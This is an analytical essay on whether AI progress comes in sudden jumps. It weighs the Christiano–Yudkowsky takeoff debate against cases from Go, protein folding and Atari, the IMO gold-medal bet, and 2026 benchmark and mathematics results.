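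AlphaGo fits Cotra's description of Christiano's picture only if one starts with the weak move-predicting networks of 2014. Programs then improved in the expected order, but the period of routine improvement, which was supposed to be long, lasted only about three years. AlphaFold 2 fits less well because a major change came late. DeepMind replaced the first AlphaFold with an entirely different design when the older methods were already fairly good.

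Cotra noticed that Christiano and Yudkowsky both thought evolution supported them. Yudkowsky had asked why elephants and dinosaurs never became as intelligent as people if bigger brains were all it took. Shulman returned to this question that evening in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*. He cited claims that IQ has a correlation of 0.6 or more with success as a scientist or doctor, but only about 0.2 with success in simple manual work, and presumed that intelligence would matter even less to an animal without hands. If so, natural selection would have favoured intelligence only weakly in most species. That supports Christiano's earlier reply about apes and makes Yudkowsky's case depend more on technologies such as AlphaGo.

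### Predictions in advance and a portfolio of bets

Christiano grew frustrated at being told that events kept surprising people who reasoned as he did. On 14 September he told Yudkowsky that anyone who wants credit for such surprises has to say something in advance about what they expect. He said it was fine if their two views made the same predictions until the end of the world, but then neither view could claim a better record.

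On 21 September, Christiano offered to bet on almost any topic Yudkowsky chose, including test results, wages, the size of industries and the economic value of language models. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't know much about the period before takeoff. He said that for most questions he would extend the trend, as Christiano would, and that he expected occasional surprises but didn't know where they would come.

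He did make one general prediction from the history of games, which was that the time between an AI first being able to do a narrow task and surpassing every human at it would keep getting shorter, as he thought it had from chess to Go. Christiano was happy to bet on this, but he also expected such transitions to take years rather than the decades they had taken in both games. A shorter transition would therefore not show which of them was right unless they had first agreed on numbers.

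Yudkowsky couldn't have picked Go in 2015 as the trend that would jump, so he wanted to bet on a portfolio of trends. Christiano would in effect sell him insurance against any of them suddenly rising faster than expected. Cotra suggested using several AI tests, including MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Christiano said he would bet if Yudkowsky could find any way to measure how often trends jump upwards.

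The portfolio is the right kind of test for a claim about how often trends break. Suppose Christiano gives each trend a 5% chance of jumping in a year, Yudkowsky gives it 15%, and the trends are independent. If one trend doesn't jump, that is hardly evidence at all. With 20 trends, the possible results are much more informative:

| Trends that jump, out of 20 | Chance if Christiano is right | Chance if Yudkowsky is right | Result favours |
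|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 4% | Christiano, by about 9 to 1 |
| 3 | 6% | 24% | Yudkowsky, by about 4 to 1 |

They never chose such numbers. Yudkowsky worried that Christiano would offer only the odds that any good forecaster would, and he didn't expect trends with two years of data behind them to break. Christiano thought that anyone who accused him of overconfidence should be glad to bet on nearly anything. Christiano had the better argument. A person can reasonably believe that the future is unpredictable, but they can't also use past surprises as proof of better judgement unless they gave probabilities that would have looked bad if the results had been different.

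They did name some signs to watch for. Yudkowsky said that spending more than $50 billion on a single project to build general AI would start to look like the world Christiano expected. Christiano said that big breaks in the relationship between a model's size and its performance would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky's view. They later agreed on an actual bet about the mathematics olympiad.

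### EfficientZero, an attempted test

On 3 November Yudkowsky thought he had found a result that contradicted Christiano's view outright. A program called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. It was based on MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, which learns how a game works instead of being given the rules. DeepMind had apparently trained MuZero on 200 million frames. Yudkowsky considered this line of research central to the pursuit of general AI, so a huge gain there would matter more than one in an obscure task.

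Christiano and Yudkowsky spent the next two days working out how large the gain was. MuZero had reached higher scores with its 200 million frames, so they couldn't measure the gain by dividing one frame count by the other. Shah noted that EfficientZero scored about 2.7 times as high as the previous best program given the same 100,000 frames. Yudkowsky correctly objected that a ratio of scores doesn't show how far ahead a program is. He wanted to know how many more frames the older program would need to catch up. Branwen estimated that it would need about four times as many.

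Christiano compared this with earlier progress. He guessed that MuZero had doubled the efficiency of the best program from a year before, which had itself been about four times as efficient as its predecessor. In the unit used for Go and proteins, that makes EfficientZero unremarkable:

> earlier progress: 4 × 2 = 8-fold in two years, or 1.5 doublings a year
>
> EfficientZero: 4-fold, or 2 doublings, which equals 16 months of progress in 12

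By these guesses it was four months ahead of trend. The estimate is uncertain, because Christiano suspected that the true gain was more than fourfold, and the paper's first author told Yudkowsky that the team had not measured the gain systematically.

The method wasn't very surprising either. MuZero learns mainly from a few numbers, such as the reward it receives. EfficientZero also learns to predict its own internal description of the next frame, which contains hundreds of numbers and so gives it much more to learn from. An academic program called SPR had done something similar in 2020, and EfficientZero essentially combined this with MuZero's search. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, said people had been talking about the idea since about 2018. A friend at DeepMind told her that the company had tried it before it focused on learning from little data, found that it didn't help, and ignored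 it for a while.

Richard Ngo, another participant, saw this as a problem for Christiano. DeepMind believed that learning from little data was important for general AI. If it had still neglected this area, then laboratories pursuing general AI can leave gaps. Christiano replied that learning Atari games in two hours was not an interesting version of the problem, and that DeepMind might well agree. His reply is plausible, but Ngo's point is important because Yudkowsky expects the decisive advance to come through such a gap.

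On 4 November Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's view depended on the decisive AI coming from mainstream research. Christiano said it did. He expected much more work to go into anything close to transformative AI than went into language models in 2021, and judged EfficientZero's problem at least a thousand times more neglected. He said his view would be seriously challenged if big AI applications came from clever insights in uncrowded fields. He would be really surprised, for example, if EfficientZero's Atari method turned out to be crucial for making robots work.

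These statements make Christiano's small-investment explanation much easier to test than when he applied it to Go, because he had set in advance a rough level of effort above which large surprises should be very rare. He was less convincing about the past. Yudkowsky said that small software companies had often beaten large ones between 1980 and 2000, and that he couldn't see how Christiano's view allowed for this. Christiano said he had mostly given up on explaining his model and would rather make predictions.

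The next day Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked why they hadn't stopped to reconsider once they had the fourfold estimate. Yudkowsky agreed that they should have. He said a fourfold gain over two years was the normal speed of software improvement, so if that figure was right, it didn't count against Christiano's view at all. A tenfold gain, he said, could have started the kind of sudden takeoff he had in mind.

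On 26 November Christiano asked for some credit because the gain had turned out smaller than Yudkowsky first thought, and because DeepMind had published similar results almost immediately despite apparently not having cared much about this measure before. Yudkowsky conceded a "Bayes point", meaning a little evidence for the person who had thought the outcome more likely, and partly blamed himself for rushing in with exciting news. But he added that even jerky progress looks smooth most of the time, so Christiano should expect to win small points in most weeks and Yudkowsky to win back larger ones every year or two.

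Christiano agreed that one case was weak evidence and should be considered alongside others. The same standard applies to AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2. Yudkowsky chose them after they had succeeded, so they can't show how often AI progress jumps unless someone also counts the trends that held during the same years.

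## Which baseline should progress be compared with?

Every estimate of a jump compares a new result with an earlier record, and people who agree on all the facts can still choose different records. Four choices matter most:

- the metric, such as Elo points, handicap stones or the number of predictions good enough to use
- the horizontal axis of the graph, which may show time, computing power, money or researchers
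- the comparison group, which may be the best public program or the best that a rival could build with equal resources
- the boundary of the field, which may take in only Go programs, all game programs or the whole of deep learning

### Stones or Elo?

Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen handicap stones as the measure in hindsight to make AlphaGo seem predictable. He asked what a graph of chess progress would look like in pawn handicaps, meaning how many pawns the stronger side could do without. He also asked whether professional dan ranks are close together in Elo or only in handicap stones. If they are close only in stones, a gap of a few stones could mean a huge difference in winning chances.

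Christiano replied that his stones were fixed Elo differences, so they already measured winning chances. He added that his graph dated from 2014, before anyone had a reason to make AlphaGo look normal. Yudkowsky accepted the point about units.

Ratings from the time suggest an answer to his question about professionals, whose ranks also seem to be close together in Elo. Fan Hui, a professional 2-dan, was rated 2,908, and Lee Sedol, a 9-dan, about 3,500. The seven ranks between them cover about 590 points, or about 85 points each, a little over a third of Christiano's figure for one stone. This estimate is based on only two players, a tiny sample.

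Yudkowsky was still right that the unit matters. On Wedd's scale, Crazy Stone was three stones below a 9-dan professional. In Elo it was about 1,570 points below Lee, or nearly seven of Christiano's stones. At a stone a year, a program would close the gap in three years on Wedd's scale and about seven on Christiano's. AlphaGo Zero was a little under six years ahead of trend by its estimated rank and about ten by Christiano's Elo calculation. Christiano's unit makes these gaps look larger, so he is unlikely to have chosen it to make AlphaGo look ordinary.

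Handicaps also stop being a useful measure near perfect play. Yudkowsky said he would not have been shocked to learn that a perfect player couldn't beat Lee after giving him nine stones. If a perfect player couldn't, even an enormous improvement in a program near that level would be worth only a few handicap stones. Elo ratings, by contrast, can keep rising as long as new programs beat old ones.

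### Scores and thresholds

Another kind of metric counts what a system can achieve. A reader of the 2021 conversations imagined drawing a horizontal line for human professionals across the graph of Go ratings. Programs' ratings could rise steadily for decades while they won almost no games against professionals, and then they would start winning most of them soon after reaching the line. At 200 points a year, the change from losing nearly always to winning nearly always is fairly quick:

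> expected score of 5% = 511 points below the opponent
>
> expected score of 95% = 511 points above the opponent
>
> 1,022 points ÷ 200 points a year = about 5 years

AlphaGo made the change much faster still. Going by their ratings, Crazy Stone would beat Fan Hui in about one game out of 280, while the AlphaGo of the same year would beat him in nearly four out of five.

AlphaFold 2's advance also looks larger when measured against a threshold. Its average score was five to seven years ahead of trend, but most of its predictions scored above 90 about eight years earlier than AlQuraishi had forecast.

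People can use a steady trend to predict when a system will cross a threshold only if they know where the threshold is. Go professionals have ratings, so anyone could have identified that threshold in advance. Nobody can do the same for an AI that improves itself. Christiano suggested asking how long each AI would take to improve itself explosively without human help, and guessed that this time would halve roughly every year. Cotra pointed out that for weak systems the answer might be "never". She thought Christiano expected the first finite time to be very long and then to fall steadily, whereas Yudkowsky expected it to be quite short. Christiano agreed that this was probably their main disagreement about self-improvement.

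### Time, computation or money

Yudkowsky warned that with the right choice of axes on a graph, even the atomic bomb could look like ordinary progress. Destruction per bomb rose enormously in 1945, but destruction per dollar rose far less, counting everything the weapons industry spent. Christiano partly agreed, but thought that after a few more years and a few tens of billions more in spending, the bomb would have become a significant, though not absurdly large, improvement per dollar. The right measure depends on its purpose. A defence ministry planning its budget may reasonably use destruction per dollar, but that measure doesn't show how much worse a single bomb became for the people of a bombed city.

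Another baseline is how quickly the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls. Christiano cited OpenAI's finding that the computation needed to train an image classifier to a given accuracy had halved in a little over a year. He predicted that halving the computation for other tasks would usually take longer than a year. In Go, OpenAI estimated that AlphaZero needed an eighth of the computation AlphaGo Zero had needed a year earlier, which is three halvings in one year. AlphaGo Zero's own advance can't be measured this way, because nobody knows how strong it would have been with the same amount of training computation as the first AlphaGo.

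On a graph of performance against training time, nearly every successful system seems to jump. In 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero went from playing random moves to outperforming the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee. In a reply quoted in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Katja Grace explained that by a discontinuity she usually means one system doing much better than a previous one. She therefore excludes fast learning within a single training run unless the finished system is far better than its predecessor. This is sensible, because nobody outside the laboratory uses the half-trained program.

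### Compared with whom?

Most estimates of AlphaGo's lead compare it with the best public programs, while Brundage preferred to compare teams with similar resources. Another option is to compare each version with DeepMind's previous one. In *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page of wiki notes, the writer asks whether Go strength jumped within DeepMind and how good its second-best attempt was.

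DeepMind's published ratings partly answer this:

> October 2015 to March 2016: 595 points in 5 months, or about 1,400 a year
>
> March 2016 to October 2017: 1,446 points in 19 months, or about 900 a year

Inside DeepMind, AlphaGo improved at roughly five times the old public rate for two years, with later versions gaining points somewhat more slowly than early ones. Self-play may have inflated all these gains. AlphaGo overtook the existing programs in the months before October 2015, but DeepMind has published no ratings for that period, so it may have included a jump. The closest thing to a second-best attempt is AlphaGo without its value network, which was still rated almost 500 points above Crazy Stone.

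DeepMind's researchers may therefore have seen fast, continuous progress where outsiders saw two or three sudden jumps. In comments after a later conversation, Christiano said that when a technology seems to appear suddenly, the main reason is usually that a big private project kept quiet for a while. His example was a project that does 20 person-years of work before announcing anything, which a team the size of DeepMind's could do in little more than a year. He thought such surprises were becoming rarer. But rival companies and governments are also outsiders, and they can't prepare for progress they haven't heard about.

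### How wide is the field?

Progress usually looks smoother in a broader field, because a jump in one part averages out with ordinary progress in the rest. If a field had 50 equally important parts and one of them jumped ten years ahead, the average would move ahead only 0.2 years. AlphaGo was a clear jump for Go programs, but it would be a smaller one for game programs in general and perhaps invisible for deep learning as a whole.

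There is no common scale of performance on which to check this. OpenAI's graph of training computation covers deep learning broadly, and AlphaGo Zero is close to its trend. Doubling every 3.4 months for five years after AlexNet gives growth of about 200,000-fold. AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much computation as AlexNet, which puts it only about two months ahead of the trend. But the graph measures computation, not performance, and OpenAI included AlphaGo Zero when it calculated the trend.

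Averaging progress across many fields can also hide the one that matters most. One commenter noted that the Manhattan Project might be a rather small step in military technology averaged over all its branches, even though its own branch had an outsized effect. Yudkowsky made a similar point about world output, which he considered the smoothest measure he knew of that didn't seem to have been chosen for its smoothness. It combines so many activities that an improvement in one hardly changes the total, so a smooth graph of world output would not help predict the sudden takeoff he expects.

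### The choices together

The table shows how many years ahead of trend each system was under different baselines. AlphaGo Zero's Elo figures include Christiano's deductions for hardware and self-play.

| Choice | Baseline | AlphaGo, 2015 | AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | AlphaZero at chess | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Elo or average score, over time | 2–5 | 8–12 | under 1 | 5–7 |
| Metric | Handicap stones, rank, thinking time or fine detail | about 4 | just under 6 | at most 6 | 8–10 |
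| Axis | Better methods only, without hardware gains | 6–8, or 1–2 with one GPU | about 26 | no data | no data |
| Axis | Money spent | no data | no data | no data | no data |
| Axis | Total number of researchers | no data | no data | no data | still about 5–7 |
| Comparison group | Rivals on similar playing hardware | 3–4 | no data | no data | no data |
| Comparison group | DeepMind's own earlier versions | no data | none | no data | no data |
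| Boundary | All game programs | no data | no data | no data | does not apply |
| Boundary | All deep learning | no data | no data | no data | no data |

Some of these figures are much weaker than others. The second row relies partly on a Go fan's estimate of AlphaGo Zero's rank and one expert's forecasts for proteins, and the 26-year figure is very rough.

Still, AlphaGo Zero can be anything from unremarkable to decades early, depending on the baseline. The first row is the best default because people were already tracking those measures before DeepMind arrived, and everybody can agree on the date. Most of the missing data concern money, staff and broader fields, and a gradualist would need those baselines to show that the jumps were predictable.

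### Adjusting for investment

The case for adjusting progress for investment is that it helps explain where jumps occur and why the jump in Go was much larger than the one in chess. A forecaster in 2014 who knew that a well-funded laboratory was about to work on Go should have expected faster progress than the trend alone implied.

How much faster depends on the rule that links spending to progress, though Christiano thought most reasonable rules would do. One such rule is that every doubling of a field's yearly spending adds the same number of rating points:

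> rating = constant + k × log₂(spending)

Suppose that spending used to double every T years and that ratings rose by 200 points a year as a result. Each doubling was then worth 200 × T points. If a laboratory arrives and doubles the field's spending D times within two years, it adds 200 × T × D points. Dividing by 200 points a year and taking off the two years that passed gives

> jump in years = T × D − 2

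The ratings cancel out. Under this rule, the size of a jump depends only on how many years of ordinary spending growth the laboratory packed into two. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Rise in spending within two years | Spending used to double every year | Every 2 years | Every 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1 year ahead | 5 | 11 |
| 100-fold | 5 | 11 | 25 |
| 1,000-fold | 8 | 18 | 38 |

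Christiano is right in that every version predicts a jump, but the same rule gives predictions from one year to 38. A hundredfold rise after a history of two-year doublings gives 11 years, close to his own estimate for AlphaGo Zero. Someone who wanted 5 or 25 years could get either by changing a number that nobody recorded. If half of the old progress came from faster chips that everyone would have had anyway, every figure in the table halves. And if hobbyists' spending hardly grew before DeepMind arrived, we can't use the old trend to estimate what extra money can buy.

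Protein prediction is a harder test because some of the numbers are known. DeepMind's 34 authors added perhaps a tenth to a field of a few hundred people, or about 0.15 of a doubling. Even if the field's staff had taken ten years to double, that increase would equal only a year and a half of normal growth. Applied to total staff, the rule therefore predicts no jump, but AlphaFold 2 was five to seven years ahead. A gradualist can count the largest team instead, but anyone who switches measures after seeing the result could explain away almost any jump.

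To avoid this, a forecaster would have to state beforehand whose effort counts, how it affects progress and how large a jump would be surprising. Christiano did part of this in a later comment about algorithms, where he guessed that big jumps account for roughly 10% of progress, on a logarithmic scale, on problems people care about, and fairly smooth improvements for the other 90%. He expected jumps to account for a smaller share on problems that people care about more.

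This guess could turn out to be wrong, which makes it useful. A rough comparison with the earlier cases gives mixed results:

- **Chess:** the 90 points from Stockfish's neural network are less than 6% of what engines have gained since 1984.
- **Go:** the 14 stones between Crazy Stone and AlphaGo Zero are about a third of all progress since the early 1980s.
- **Proteins:** AlphaFold 2's 25 points are nearly half of the rise in scores on hard targets since 2002.

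Christiano can discount Go because few people cared enough about it to work on it. Protein structure prediction is harder for him to discount, although CASP's score is not logarithmic and one field is not enough to refute a claim about the average.

Smooth progress may also draw people to a field, instead of resulting from their numbers. One commenter argued that a field with many small improvements to find attracts many people, because the work is profitable and they don't need to be exceptional to contribute. If progress depends on a few large insights, only the few people who can find them are attracted. Crowded fields would then progress smoothly because their problems allow many small improvements, and adding people to a field without such problems wouldn't make its progress smooth. The evidence from games fits this account as well as it fits Christiano's, since chess may have offered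 more small improvements than Go. If the commenter is right, heavy spending on AI is a less reliable sign of smooth progress than Christiano believes.

### Balloons and aeroplanes

In a comment on the published log of the November 2021 conversations, a reader objected that Christiano's predictions depend on where one draws the boundary of a field. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers began, but flight in general was somewhat crowded, because it included balloons and airships. The commenter added that when a small company beats large ones, one can always say that it was alone in working on its particular problem, even if its industry was crowded. After a sudden AI takeoff, a gradualist could likewise say that AI was crowded but that the decisive method, "Technology X", was not.

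Christiano replied by defining the field by its task. He would be surprised if a technology few people were working on rapidly overtook the best existing one at something people care a lot about, even something as broad as making money. He accepted that this sometimes happens, but thought it accounts for a minority of progress. Under this definition, he can't exempt Technology X from his expectation by calling it a new field, because many people would already have been working on the tasks it took over.

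He expects instead that a new technology will usually start out worse than the old one and improve faster. In an important area, people would notice and invest in it well before it caught up, so observers could watch two smooth curves approach each other and cross. Leela Chess Zero fits this pattern, since it narrowly lost one championship final to Stockfish before it won the next.

Branwen, arguing against Christiano, gave the example of horses. People had bred horses for speed for thousands of years, but anyone who forecast the future of transport from that progress would have failed to predict the car. Christiano answered that cars replaced horses slowly and that many bad cars came before the good ones. Another commenter pointed out that the bad cars attracted little attention, so people who had invested in horses could still be taken by surprise.

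Christiano's definition by task mostly handles the example of the aeroplane, which didn't rapidly replace older forms of transport. It works less well for AlphaFold 2, because hundreds of researchers were already working on the same task. The curves had been approaching since at least 2016, and DeepMind had won the CASP contest in 2018. Observers had the warning he expects, but they couldn't tell from it how large the next step would be.

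The commenter who raised the objection suggested that a new idea more often changes the slope of a progress curve than causes a jump. The first version may be only slightly better than the old technology, and then progress speeds up. Forecasts from the old trend fail in either case. A change of slope may describe Go well, since DeepMind's ratings rose about five times as fast as the old public trend. The commenter added that software takes less work than most technologies to turn from an idea into a working product, so a change of slope can soon look like a jump.

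### What the adjustment leaves in place

Adjusting for investment helps to explain a jump, but it doesn't give people more time to prepare. Even if DeepMind's spending fully accounted for its programs' strength, Go professionals went within about two years from beating every public program to having no chance against the best one.

In September 2021 Christiano said that AI takeoff could be even faster if human investment rose sharply just before it. If self-improving AI were like Go, the field might grow from a few individuals to Google spending $10 billion within a few years. Yudkowsky said that his view allowed for this but didn't depend on it. On a graph of progress against spending, such a takeoff might look smooth. Governments and safety researchers would still have only those few years to respond, perhaps with no warning except the rise in spending.

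## Has progress still jumped since AI became heavily funded?

If jumps come from low investment, they should have become rarer and smaller since 2021, because far more money and many more people have gone into AI. On broad measures of AI ability, recent jumps have been small. But in some individual fields, especially mathematics, AI has caused larger jumps than AlphaGo Zero did in Go.

### The olympiad bet

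The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest that gives some of the world's best school-age mathematicians six problems over two days. Christiano and Yudkowsky exchanged forecasts about it in November 2021, and Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* set out the final terms the following February. The bet was on whether an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal, under the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more.

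They bet credit as forecasters instead of money, and measured it in bits. One bit doubles the weight an observer should give the winner relative to the loser:

> gold medal: log₂(16% ÷ 8%) = 1 bit for Yudkowsky
>
> no gold medal: log₂(92% ÷ 84%) = 0.13 bits for Christiano

Christiano later played down this reading, because neither man had thought very carefully about the question. He had first thought that gold by 2025 was out of reach. He raised his estimate within days, after looking up old problems and medal thresholds and noticing that the problems might happen to suit a machine. He expected any success to come from a specialised theorem prover and thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve the hard combinatorics problems.

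Shortly before the 2025 contest, he posted detailed rules on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI had to solve enough problems completely, taking no more than four and a half hours on each day's set, and its developers could not adjust it after seeing the problems. He added that public progress in AI mathematics since the bet had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

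In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems, scoring 35 points out of 42. Google DeepMind announced its own gold medal the following Monday, according to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*. OpenAI said it had used only general-purpose methods, which Christiano had thought unlikely. A reader commented under Christiano's original post that Christiano had confirmed the result and the market had paid out "yes".

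Yudkowsky won the bet, although he had put the odds at about five to one against. Other people had been more optimistic than either man, since the market's price was still 40% after an early trader bet it down from 58%. The result surprised even some of those who produced it. In 2021, Alexander Wei, later a member of OpenAI's olympiad team, forecast that AI would score 30% by July 2025 on MATH, the set of competition problems Cotra had suggested for a bet. He recalled in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* that he had thought everyone else was too optimistic. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, he said he still considered gold in 2025 really unlikely after joining OpenAI.

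### Fast progress, but was it a jump?

Christiano had written in advance how a gold medal would change his forecasts. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to about 50%. He would raise them less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems, and in 2025 neither company's model solved the hardest one.

He also warned that the bet was a poor test of whether progress is continuous. Few people had worked on theorem proving, little money depended on it, and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. He and Yudkowsky had looked for a disagreement that would test their views more directly but hadn't found one. After the market paid out, one reader admitted losing track of which views the bet was supposed to separate. The bet mainly tested how soon AI would reach a certain level, rather than how smoothly it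 would get there.

The results don't look like a big jump. AlphaProof, a specialised DeepMind system, had solved four of the six problems in 2024, so the best result improved by one problem in a year. Language models improved faster. The best public ones could solve two of six problems on the 2025 American olympiad, a similar contest, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*. But Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any that AI had solved before. With a different set of problems, the same models might have won silver, and Christiano would have won the bet.

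### A broad index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The field is crowded, since thirteen developers released models listed on the index between January and August 2026.

The highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, Epoch AI finds. None of the 13 models that set records up to June 2026 was more than about 1.7 points above the trend line, or six weeks of progress. Some of that closeness is automatic, because Epoch AI fitted the line to those same models. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, is a fairer test because Epoch AI fitted the line before it existed. It scored 174:

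> trend for 9 November 2026 = 167.9 points
>
> (174 − 167.9) ÷ 14 points a year = 0.44 years, or about 5 months ahead

That is at the top of the range in which Epoch AI expected 90% of new records to fall. The jump is smaller when measured against the previous record, 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 beat it by five points, which equals a little over four months of progress. Epoch AI's data from 1 September don't include GPT-6 Astra, so the two records were at most ten weeks apart, and Fable 5.2 was two to four months ahead of the trend.

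Even these small figures may be too high. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, three points below the model's later score. If whatever raised Astra's score also raised Fable 5.2's, then Fable 5.2 is less than three months ahead of the old trend. By comparison, AlphaFold 2 was five to seven years ahead of its trend.

So far this is what Christiano predicted for a crowded field, but the trend changed in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Until then the best score had risen by about 6 points a year. The first reasoning model to set a record, o1-mini, was only seven or eight months ahead of the old trend, but the best score then rose more than twice as fast as before. Extending the old trend to November 2026 gives a score of about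 146. Fable 5.2 scored 28 points higher, which is more than four years of progress at the old rate.

A forecaster who trusted the trend in August 2024 would therefore have been badly wrong two years later, even though no single model jumped far. This supports Yudkowsky's complaint that people extrapolate trends without knowing what the next method will be, but not his picture of one group pulling far ahead. The Chinese company DeepSeek had a reasoning model that scored higher than o1-mini by January 2025, and Google held the record by March. Faster growth in spending may also explain part of the steeper slope, because the index doesn't adjust for it.

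### Tests that leap

An index that averages many tests can hide a large change in one of them. The Remote Labor Index is a single test that measures how often AI completes real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, from start to finish. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026.

Two Anthropic models account for much of that gain. Claude Opus 4.8, from late May, succeeded on 8.3% of projects, and Claude Fable 5, released twelve days later, succeeded on 16.1%. On Epoch AI's broader scale, they were less than five points apart, or about four months of ordinary progress. A modest gain in general ability nearly doubled the success rate because a freelance project fails if any essential part of it fails.

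Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. It tests whether an AI can work out how to solve unfamiliar interactive puzzles. When ARC Prize, the foundation behind it, launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all the puzzles, while the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, and Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Over the same eight months, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 15 points, a little over a year of progress.

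ARC-AGI-3 had no earlier trend, so nobody can calculate how many years ahead these scores are. Scores also started low partly because its designers chose tasks that humans found easy and AI didn't. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% when the test ran on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, so the software around a model can raise its score by 30 percentage points. Scores like these are weak evidence of a discontinuity, though they are good evidence that AI can go from failing at a task to mostly succeeding within months.

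### Famous open problems

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Thirty-two of the top 100 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

Matrix multiplication has an even more precise record. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers in the obvious way takes about n³ steps, and mathematicians have tried to lower the exponent since Volker Strassen brought it to 2.807 in 1969. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd reached 2.3755 in 1990, and 34 more years of work lowered it only to 2.3713. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and in November proved that no method can have a lower exponent.

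| Record | Earlier pace | Gain in 2026 | Lead over the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most-discussed problems | under 1 a year, 1992–2025 | 32 | at least 34 years |
| 100 most-discussed problems | 4 a year, the best earlier year | 32 | 7.5 years |
| Matrix exponent | 0.00012 a year, 1990–2024 | 0.121 | about 1,000 years |
| Matrix exponent | 0.0079 a year, 1969–2024 | 0.121 | 13 years |

The arithmetic behind the thousand-year figure is right, but the figure mostly shows that the old approach had stalled. The 13-year figure, which includes the productive years before 1990, is still a substantial discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard. For the list of problems, 7.5 years is far too low, because mathematicians would have had to repeat their best year every year.

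The evaluation group METR, in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), considers counting solved problems a crude measure and finds the value of AI's contributions difficult to quantify. Counts can also rise without new solutions. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but people had solved some of them years earlier and nobody had updated the list. The pace can't last either. Tao (2026), a leading mathematician, compares good open problems to a non-renewable resource that AI is mining. But none of this could make ordinary progress look like a jump of decades.

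Mathematicians were surprised. On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. One result was a large step towards proving the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are spaced. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function all lie on a single line in the middle of a strip. Mathematicians had only been able to rule out zeros in a sliver of the strip that narrows along its length. OpenAI's model ruled them out in a quarter of the strip. Tim Santens, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought such a result was "complete science fiction".

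On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the full hypothesis using the company's internal models. A weaker result had come first, as Christiano would expect, and a rival company was close behind. But the weaker result came only six and a half weeks earlier, so the field had very little time to adjust.

### Was mathematics a neglected field?

The 100 most-discussed problems are almost by definition the ones that had received the most attention from mathematicians, yet progress in the field still jumped. Christiano can reply that little money had gone into automated mathematics, a point he made about theorem proving before the bet was settled.

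However, spending on the problems themselves explains almost none of the progress. OpenAI solved ten major open problems in August 2026 with about $2,000 of computation, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly $100 to $1,000 for each of the October results. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems, so even at $1,000 an attempt, the computation would have cost about $4 million. The Riemann result didn't come from the standard procedure and probably needed much more computation.

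The money that mattered went into building a general model, as it had to some extent with AlphaFold 2. A gradualist who counts this general investment can explain why mathematics advanced. But every other field can benefit from the same investment, so counting a field's own researchers and budget no longer shows whether a jump could happen there.

Part of the advance came from tools that mathematicians already had. Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that a construction he had used for years appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Leech and colleagues note that the Riemann paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Protein researchers had likewise left complementary methods in separate laboratories. A crowded field can have many unused combinations of methods if no one person knows them all, and an AI that has read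 the whole literature can find many of these combinations at once.

Most of the results were not counterexamples, which can be easier to find than general proofs. Leech and colleagues classify only 21% of the October results as counterexamples. djbinder finds about the same share among AI's solutions to the 300 most-discussed problems, and a quarter among human results of the past decade.

### Did AI jump, or only the fields it entered?

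AI's mathematical ability seems to have grown much more steadily than the list of problems it has solved. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports scores of 34% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 43% for Mythos Preview and 55% for Mythos 5 on RiemannBench, a test of research-level mathematics. All three models were available by June 2026, before AI solved most of the famous problems. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 170 on mathematics, only four points above its overall score at the time.

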